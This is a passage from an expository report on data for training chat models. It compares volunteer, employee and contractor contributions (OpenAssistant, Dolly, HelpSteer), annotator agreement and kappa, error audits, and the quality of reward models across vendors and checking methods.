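The same limit applies to all the data a laboratory orders. If its data lacks Hindi, it can ask a vendor for 5,000 demonstrations by native speakers, and if it lacks cardiology, it can hire cardiologists. But the new data will still lack whatever the order leaves out. If a laboratory orders medical questions in Hindi written by doctors, few will be phrased the way a frightened parent would ask them. Checking the data against the order won't reveal the gap, because every record is what the laboratory asked for. Prompts from customers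 help, since customers ask for things nobody thought to specify, but these prompts can't represent people who don't use the product.

Outsiders can rarely see what a laboratory specified or why. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices involved, including whether contributors should represent the wider population and whether they should be removed for giving too many unexpected answers. It finds that developers make these choices very differently and that their technical reports often explain the reasons only partly or not at all. A company needs a cross-section of the public if it wants to know what the public prefers, but if it wants contractors to apply its own policy, it needs people who understand that policy.

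### Do people from different backgrounds judge differently?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dalia Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 28% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models behaved differently depending on which group's judgements they were fine-tuned on.

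Even with rating differences this large, a person's background affects preference data only if it changes which response they prefer. If men rate every response as slightly less toxic than women do, both groups will still rank the responses in the same order, and a reward model trained on either group's rankings will learn the same thing.

Individuals within the same group also differ a great deal. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier found in 2024 that raters' traits, such as age, gender and politics, explained less than 10% of the variation in several earlier datasets. Most of those datasets concerned matters like offensive language, so the figure may differ for chatbot responses. But if it is roughly right, a laboratory that balances its contractors by age and sex will still miss most of the disagreement.

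People also don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use saved information about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were especially likely to change, so the researchers used only strong ones to test models.

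This inconsistency makes differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose each person has a settled preference, and each choice matches it with probability c, independently of the others. The same person then chooses the same response twice with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 0.68 when c is 0.8. Two people with the same settled preference also agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite preferences agree 32% of the time. If two people share a settled preference on a fraction s of the comparisons, their agreement rate is:

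0.32 + 0.36s

If s is 0.9 for two people from the same country and 0.7 for two from different countries, the real difference is 20 points. The agreement rates are 64.4% and 57.2%, only 7.2 points apart, which a small study could easily miss. The calculation ignores ties, and 75 comparisons give only a rough estimate of c, but any random inconsistency shrinks the difference in the same way.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that contributors' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, rather than being random, in two datasets of human feedback. They argue that many responses don't express real preferences, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it. Removing the most inconsistent contributors changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

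Removing careless people is meant to change some verdicts, but it may also remove a point of view. If people working in a second language contradict themselves more often, a filter for consistency will reduce their share of the judgments. OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers filtered out differing views more directly.

Even a representative group can choose only from the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) drew representative samples totalling 15,000 people from five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. Suppose someone asks whether to move abroad against their parents' wishes, and a contributor is shown four responses that all recommend following one's own ambitions. A contributor who thinks family comes first can pick the politest, but the ranking won't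 show that they disagreed with all four.

To fix this, the researchers prompted a model to write sets of deliberately different responses. This made training much better at picking up differing preferences, and they used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons for public release. OpenAssistant's data may have some of this variety by chance, because different people often wrote the competing replies. But most messages had only two replies, so its volunteers usually had few views to choose between.

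## Which source gives better training data?

Neither OpenAssistant nor Databricks seems to have published an error rate for its data, so most of the evidence about quality comes from partial audits and from models trained on the data.

### Errors in the data

Kilcher and colleagues used Detoxify to compare deleted and retained OpenAssistant messages, and their comparison is the closest thing to an audit of the project's data. It covers only English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, and it measures offensiveness, not accuracy.

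Outsiders have examined Dolly 15k more closely. *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning*, by Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, describes a community effort to clean the dataset. An "important percentage" of the records that volunteers reviewed needed at least one change, most often to the response. Some of these changes may not have corrected errors, because Argilla asked reviewers to make responses complete and concise as well as correct. Reviewers could also have missed errors, since only one person checked each record. In a sample of the cleaned records, the question "Is social media good for you?" is still labelled as creative writing.

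Cleanlab published specific examples of faults in Dolly:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread passage | The response picks Mario Liebers, born in 1960, as the oldest in a list that includes Matthias Liebers, born in 1958 |
| Self-contradiction | The response lists Siberian huskies as both birds and dogs |
| False premise | The question credits Alex Prager with a job that the passage gives to Kathy Ryan, and the response plays along |
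| Misplaced text | The instruction asks for "these states" to be sorted by time zone, and the response is the unsorted list of states |
| Spelling | The response puts Babylon in "Irag" |

A colleague who read these records would have caught most of the faults in seconds. But Cleanlab, which sells the software that found them, chose its examples from the lowest-scoring records, so the examples don't show how common such faults are.

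Some corrections besides the one about Santos-Dumont are also doubtful. One employee asked when the world celebrates Hindi Diwas and answered 10 January. Cleanlab changed this to 14 September, the date of Hindi Diwas in India, but World Hindi Day is on 10 January, so the employee was probably right. Another employee classed cockroaches and caterpillars as reptiles, and Cleanlab left that error in place and corrected only the spelling of "snake".

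Estimating Dolly's error rate would require checking a random sample of its records. If 5% of 400 sampled records were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%.

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for label errors in 11 datasets for training models to be harmless, some of them built from the work of Anthropic's contractors. Cleaning the data by hand would have cost too much, so they used an automated method, which found and fixed an average of 6.16% of the labels. Models learned better from the corrected data. The labels recorded judgements such as whether a conversation was safe, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many of Dolly's answers are false, but it does show that paying people doesn't prevent errors.

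The damage from labelling errors depends on whether they are random. If people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, but 6% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 85.2% of the comparisons in the data. A reward model with enough data would learn a score gap of ln(0.852/0.148), or 1.75, instead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so it would still score A higher. But if contributors consistently pick the more confident response without checking it, their errors all favour the same kind of answer, and collecting more data from them won't help.

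### How often do contributors agree?

Agreement is cheaper to measure than accuracy, because nobody has to know the right answer. Researchers have reported these rates for judgements of which response is better:

| Who judged | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's screened contractors, with one another | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's unscreened contractors, with one another | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's researchers, with its contractors | About 63% |
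| Contractors for *HREF* | 67.0% |
| Crowdworkers for *LIMA*, with one another | 82% |
| The authors of *LIMA*, with one another | 78% |

OpenAI's figures come from Ouyang and colleagues, and Anthropic's from Bai and colleagues. *HREF* (2024) presents a test of how well models follow instructions. Its researchers gave 50 people a short qualifying exam, hired the top 16 and paid them $16 an hour. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave half a point when one person called a tie and the other didn't, which makes their rates slightly different from the others.

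On this evidence, employees don't agree with one another noticeably more than contractors do. In an earlier study of summaries, OpenAI researchers agreed 73% of the time, almost exactly the rate for the screened contractors. The four-point gap between crowdworkers and authors in *LIMA* is weak evidence of a difference, because it comes from only 50 examples.

The task has a clearer effect on how often people agree. In *HREF*, the same 16 people agreed 59.5% of the time on one category of task and 74.3% on another. A project could therefore raise its agreement rate considerably just by choosing easier questions.

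Nvidia's agreement figures look much better, but they use a different measure. Cohen's kappa compares agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two people choose between two responses and chance would give 50%, the 72.6% agreement of OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. Nvidia used a weighted version for scores on a scale:

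κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two people's scores for the same response, and D_e is what that average would be if their scores were unrelated. Because the differences are squared, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 0 to 4, have a standard deviation of 1.27, so D_e is about 3.2. If two people always differed by exactly one point, their weighted kappa would be about 0.69, even though they never gave the same score.

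Wang, Dong and colleagues reported the weighted kappa at three stages of their work on HelpSteer2:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.169 |
| After clearer guidance, more reviews and removal of unreliable work | 0.706 | 0.387 |
| After removal of the responses that people disagreed about most | 0.791 | 0.428 |

Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly every response was coherent. The average score was 3.6 out of 4, which left little variation for people to agree about.

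Some of the improvement in agreement on helpfulness must be real, because the vendor explained how the guidelines applied to confusing cases and at least two people reviewed each annotation. But Nvidia also had up to five people rate each response and kept the ratings of the three who agreed most. If five people chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping those three would produce perfect agreement from guesswork. The effect is much weaker on Nvidia's longer scale, but the final kappa still partly reflects the filter.

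The same is true of HelpSteer3-Preference, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.890. They also kept the three closest judgements of each pair and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

Nvidia and its vendor discarded about half of the annotations for HelpSteer2. Contractors are paid even for discarded work, at least in principle, but volunteers might stop contributing if they learned that a project had thrown out half of what they did.

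### What does low agreement mean?

Careless contributors give answers that conflict with other people's and with their own earlier ones, so repeated tasks and test questions with obvious answers can expose them. Vague instructions make even careful contributors disagree with each other. If nobody has explained whether "coherent" means coherent with the rest of the conversation or only within the response, some will choose the first meaning and others the second, and each person will still be using the same meaning the next day.

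*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) reports a misunderstanding among students who labelled opinions about food, service, ambience and price in German restaurant reviews. Two students marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as neutral, when they should have left it blank. Agreement was only 51–52% in two of the five batches, compared with 82–85% in the others. The two students made this mistake consistently, so asking them the same questions again would not have revealed it. A better explanation would have fixed it, and the researchers added a warning before crowdworkers started the same task.

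Other disagreements survive good instructions. One person finds a four-paragraph answer about campfires thorough and another finds it tedious.

Annotators may also disagree because two responses are about equally good. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of chat models, reports more agreement on pairs with a clear difference. Meta's reward model for helpfulness showed the same pattern. It matched the contractor's choice 80.7% of the time when the contractor had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the contractor had called the difference negligible or was unsure. A low overall agreement rate may therefore come from hard comparisons, even if the annotators were careful.

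### How well did OpenAssistant's own models do?

Kilcher and colleagues tested their models on general language questions, chat, a collection of tests called OpenAI Evals, and coding:

| Model | Language questions | Chat rating | OpenAI Evals | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B before fine-tuning | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
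| Falcon 40B, OpenAssistant mixed with other data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 30B, supervised fine-tuning | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, reinforcement learning | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

A model trained only on the volunteers' top-ranked conversations got the best chat rating, ahead of ChatGPT, but it was far behind ChatGPT on coding and OpenAI Evals. The volunteers had evidently taught it to answer in a way people like, which is easier than teaching it to program.

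Kilcher and colleagues wrote that their models consistently beat the ones they started from. But the gains on language questions were small, and the smallest model, Pythia 12B, didn't improve, scoring 60.33 before fine-tuning and 60.28 after.

Reinforcement learning raised the LLaMA model's chat rating by 89 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 63% of direct comparisons with its earlier version. It also lowered the model's coding score by a quarter and barely changed the other scores.

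The researchers' suspicion that they had ranked the wrong kind of text is plausible. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score the chatbot's own responses. Suppose the volunteers' worst replies are lazy one-liners and the chatbot's worst responses are long, fluent and false. A reward model trained on the volunteers' replies will learn to penalise lazy replies but give high scores to fluent falsehoods, because it has rarely seen any ranked last.

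Kilcher and colleagues planned to test the idea by collecting rankings of their own model's responses. Meta's practice gives it some support. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chatbot changes, so Meta gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each round of training. Volunteers, employees and contractors could all do this kind of ranking. OpenAssistant's difficulty therefore came at least partly from what it asked volunteers to rank, not from their being unpaid.

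### The same model trained on OpenAssistant and Dolly

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of volunteers' and employees' demonstrations in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 13B on each of 12 datasets, put all the data in the same chat format and gave every model the same tests. Their version of OpenAssistant's data had 34,795 examples, and their version of Dolly had 15,011.

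| Test | Before fine-tuning | Dolly | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 42.3 | 45.6 | 43.3 |
| School mathematics | 14.5 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| Reasoning | 39.3 | 28.4 | 39.6 |
| Questions in 11 languages | 43.2 | 46.5 | 33.4 |
| Coding | 28.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| Open-ended requests (win rate against text-davinci-003) | – | 13.7 | 58.1 |
| Average of all six | – | 30.5 | 36.9 |

OpenAssistant has the higher average, but its lead comes entirely from the open-ended requests. Without them, Dolly averages 33.9, OpenAssistant 32.6 and the original model 33.6.

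There are good reasons to distrust that row. GPT-4 judged the answers, and across models its verdicts had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. OpenAssistant responses in the training data averaged 212 tokens, compared with 91 for Dolly, so the OpenAssistant model probably won many comparisons by writing more. Also, 188 of the 805 test requests came from OpenAssistant's own evaluation set and may resemble its training data.

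Even so, length alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 58.1 to 13.7. Conover had warned that a model trained on short answers gives short answers, and users often want more than a sentence.

On the language test, the model trained on Dolly did much better than the one trained on OpenAssistant, even though Dolly is almost all English and OpenAssistant covers 35 languages. In this test, the model has to find the answer in a given passage. Databricks' employees did the same task with Wikipedia passages when they wrote Dolly's data, while OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly answered from their own knowledge or research. Training on examples of the tested task apparently helped more than training on the tested languages.

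OpenAssistant had a clear advantage in safety. When the researchers tried to provoke hateful text about particular groups, the OpenAssistant model produced it 5.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the Dolly model and 82.6% for the original model. The volunteers' guidelines covered requests for harmful content, whereas none of Dolly's eight categories asked employees to show how an assistant should refuse. On a test of common misconceptions, 48.6% of the OpenAssistant model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 32.9% for the Dolly model.

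Some machine-written data also did well. A version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 averaged 37.6, slightly above OpenAssistant, while the original Alpaca averaged 29.0. Conversations shared by ChatGPT users averaged 42.0. In 2023, a developer who ignored the legal risk could therefore have got a better average from a strong model's answers than from either group of people.

The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained several models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data mixture. Pythia, the family Databricks used for its second Dolly model, averaged 26.2, and Llama 2 averaged 45.7. That gap is three times the one between the Dolly and OpenAssistant datasets, so the Dolly model's poor reputation is weak evidence about the quality of Databricks employees' writing.

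### Can a thousand good examples be enough?

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations and called the result LIMA. They also fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. Crowdworkers compared the two models' answers to 300 prompts and preferred LIMA's more often.

LIMA took 600 of its training examples from the public websites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing research dataset. Its researchers wrote the other 200 in a deliberately uniform style. None of the examples came from contractors hired to write them. In effect, LIMA combined the work of unpaid writers, much of which readers had already voted on, with examples written by a very small group of employees.

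The researchers also tested how much their selection mattered. They trained one copy of a smaller LLaMA on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Among other things, the filters required a good score from the site's users and removed very short answers. ChatGPT graded both models for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the one trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. Both sets of answers came from the same community, so the choice of contributors can't explain the difference, but ChatGPT's tendency to rate longer answers higher may explain some of it.

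LIMA's demonstrations, like Dolly's, covered only single questions. Adding 30 handwritten conversations greatly improved LIMA's ability to keep a conversation going, so Databricks might have been able to fill the same gap in Dolly's data in an afternoon.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn how to present it. That fits their results, which mostly concern ordinary questions and writing. The results don't show that a thousand examples could teach a model to do a banker's or an engineer's work, and laboratories now buy much of their data to teach that kind of work.

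### Did contractors' rankings train better reward models?

Wang, Dong and colleagues ran a similar comparison for preference data. They trained copies of Llama 3 70B as reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the reward model rates the better response higher, averaged over four categories.

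| Training data | Contributors | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Contractors | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Contractors | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | Contractors | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

Contractors produced the best dataset, HelpSteer2, and also the two worst. The volunteers' rankings came second. They matched HelpSteer2 on easy chat and nearly matched it on reasoning, but did worse on safety and on hard chat, where both responses may look good.

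The two Nvidia datasets show how much paid collections can vary. HelpSteer used about 200 people and one rating per response. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 people and at least three ratings per response, and its responses came from stronger models. The overall score was nearly 23 points higher with HelpSteer2 than with HelpSteer, more than twice the gap between OpenAssistant and HelpSteer2.

HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs and HH-RLHF has more than 160,000, so size can't account for HelpSteer2's success. The type of label may be part of the explanation. Nvidia's contractors scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length, which is information a simple ranking doesn't contain. The reward model learned to predict all five scores, and Wang, Dong and colleagues think this helped it to separate a good answer from a merely long one.

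RewardBench has since lost much of its value. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that the best models score above 95%, and that in some of its mathematics questions the right and wrong answers are formatted differently, so a reward model can choose correctly without doing any mathematics.

OpenAssistant's demonstrations did not stay useful as long as its rankings. When Wang, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on them, the model scored 6.75 out of 10 on the MT Bench chat test. The same pretrained model scored 7.96 after training on a newer collection that was about 93% machine-written. The researchers attributed the difference to the uneven quality of the volunteers' answers. But the newer collection was larger, and the second model processed twice as many examples in training. Its answers were also more than twice as long, which may have raised the scores GPT-4 gave them. Whatever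 the cause, by 2024 a developer could get a better chatbot from machine-written demonstrations that carried no restriction from OpenAI.

### How much do vendors and instructions matter?

Meta found that data from different vendors and platforms could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". *Llama 2* doesn't name the vendors or say how large the difference was. The finding still matters because Meta bought data on a large scale and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. A developer can't assume that contractor data from different suppliers will be equally useful for training.

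Meta also reported notably better results after it replaced millions of examples from other people's datasets with a smaller number from its own vendors. It stopped collecting these examples at 27,540. Its researchers then compared 180 of the contractors' answers with the newly trained model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often as good. They moved more of their effort to rankings and eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

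In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's contractors judged English and coding responses and usually called one response "better", while Translated's contractors judged other languages and more often called one "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they dated from before April 2023. But the coding prompts came from the same collection, and Scale AI's contractors still usually chose "better" for those, so the age of the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Because language, subject and vendor all changed together, it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

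The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B on different parts of the data. The reward model trained on Translated's judgements did best on RM-Bench, a newer test of whether length and formatting bias reward models. It scored 82.4%, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on Scale AI's judgements. When choosing between a short correct answer and a long incorrect one, the Translated model was right 78.3% of the time and the Scale AI model 59.8%.

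Even within this one project, which vendor's data was better depended on how it was used. The ranking reversed when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the Scale AI reward model, but only to 69.8 with the Translated one.

The instructions given to annotators can also matter more than their expertise. Nvidia required its coding contractors to have worked as software engineers. A reward model trained only on their judgements scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained only on the science judgements scored 66.7%. The engineers had followed guidelines to consider comments and coding style, but the test counted only whether the code worked, so they may have judged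 well by Nvidia's standard.

### Human, machine and combined checking

The cleanest evidence about design comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which reports experiments on checking existing preference data. The researchers began with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several tests, then had the same people check three similar sets of new comparisons in different ways:

| What the checkers had | Average score of the reward model | Gain |
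|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full procedure, with search engines and language models as tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided checking could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much too large to be chance. The same people produced the larger gain once they had better guidance and tools.

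In a separate experiment, the researchers compared people with language models as checkers. Checking by people added 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone added 0.1. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already judged improved their work by 0.9 points. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledged that weak machine judges might explain the result, so today's models would probably do better on their own.

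More data helped little unless it was checked. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the initial model, but about 290,000 checked ones were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The researchers also improved their final model by taking comparisons that had failed the checks and swapping the winner and loser, which could only have worked if many of the original labels were backwards.

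### Experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model

Donhauser and colleagues came closer than anyone else here to changing only the contributors. Four kinds of annotator labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task they picked a topic and decided whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder one they also marked the exact words that the opinion was about. The researchers then trained the same models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 sentences that two experts had labelled. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the scores out of 100 were:

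| Annotators | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model (Gemma 3 27B) | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The sources were almost interchangeable on the easier task, but the expert's lead over the crowdworkers grew from less than one point there to six points on the harder task. The students did well on the easier task even though two of them had misread the guidelines. Three students labelled each sentence and the majority decided the label, so two students could outvote one who was wrong.

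Agreement was a poor guide to the value of the labels, since a model can make the same mistake consistently. On the harder task, five runs of the language model agreed 90% of the time, compared with 51% for the students and 32% for the crowdworkers. But a Llama model trained on the students' labels did better than one trained on the language model's labels.

The comparison somewhat favours the expert. The one expert in the comparison was a doctoral student who had worked on the original dataset and corrected its existing labels instead of starting from scratch. Other experts had written the test answers, and the student may have judged unclear cases the same way they did. Donhauser and colleagues couldn't rule out that some students and crowdworkers had used chatbots, a problem that affects most recent comparisons of human and machine labels.

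The exact scores don't apply to chatbots. Whether a diner liked the soup usually has a right answer and only a few possible labels, while a request for advice has many acceptable replies. The study also included no volunteers working for a cause and no company staff. The growing gap on the harder task probably does apply, because chatbot training has also moved from judgements most people could make to work that needs a specialist.

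### Separating the contributors from the design

Most of the large differences in these studies arose within a single type of contributor, so a project can get much better or worse data without switching between volunteers, employees and contractors. Filtering improved the Stack Exchange answers, guidance and tools improved the checking in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and paid contractors supplied both the best and the worst of the four reward-model datasets.

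OpenAssistant and Dolly differ in nearly every respect, including size, answer length, type of task, guidelines and reviewing. If Databricks had asked its employees for long answers and had colleagues review them, its dataset might have been much more like OpenAssistant's. A fairer test would be to train models on the same number of examples from each, matched for length and type of task, though the difference in reviewing would remain.

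The effect of the collection date is even harder to separate from the effect of the source. HelpSteer2's contractors judged responses from much better models than Anthropic's contractors saw in 2022. Even if both groups had been equally careful, HelpSteer2's comparisons would have been more useful for training a 2024 model. Dolly and OpenAssistant have not changed since 2023, while laboratories can order new data whenever their models improve.

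A proper experiment would give volunteers, employees and contractors the same 2,000 prompts, guidelines and reviewers, then train copies of one model on each set of answers. It would need several companies and several vendors, since a single vendor might be unusually good or bad. Even then, the groups would differ in more than pay. Volunteers would skip prompts that bored them, employees would fit the work around their regular jobs, and vendors would send whoever had passed their tests. Requiring everyone to answer every prompt would remove those differences, but they are much of what distinguishes the three arrangements in practice.
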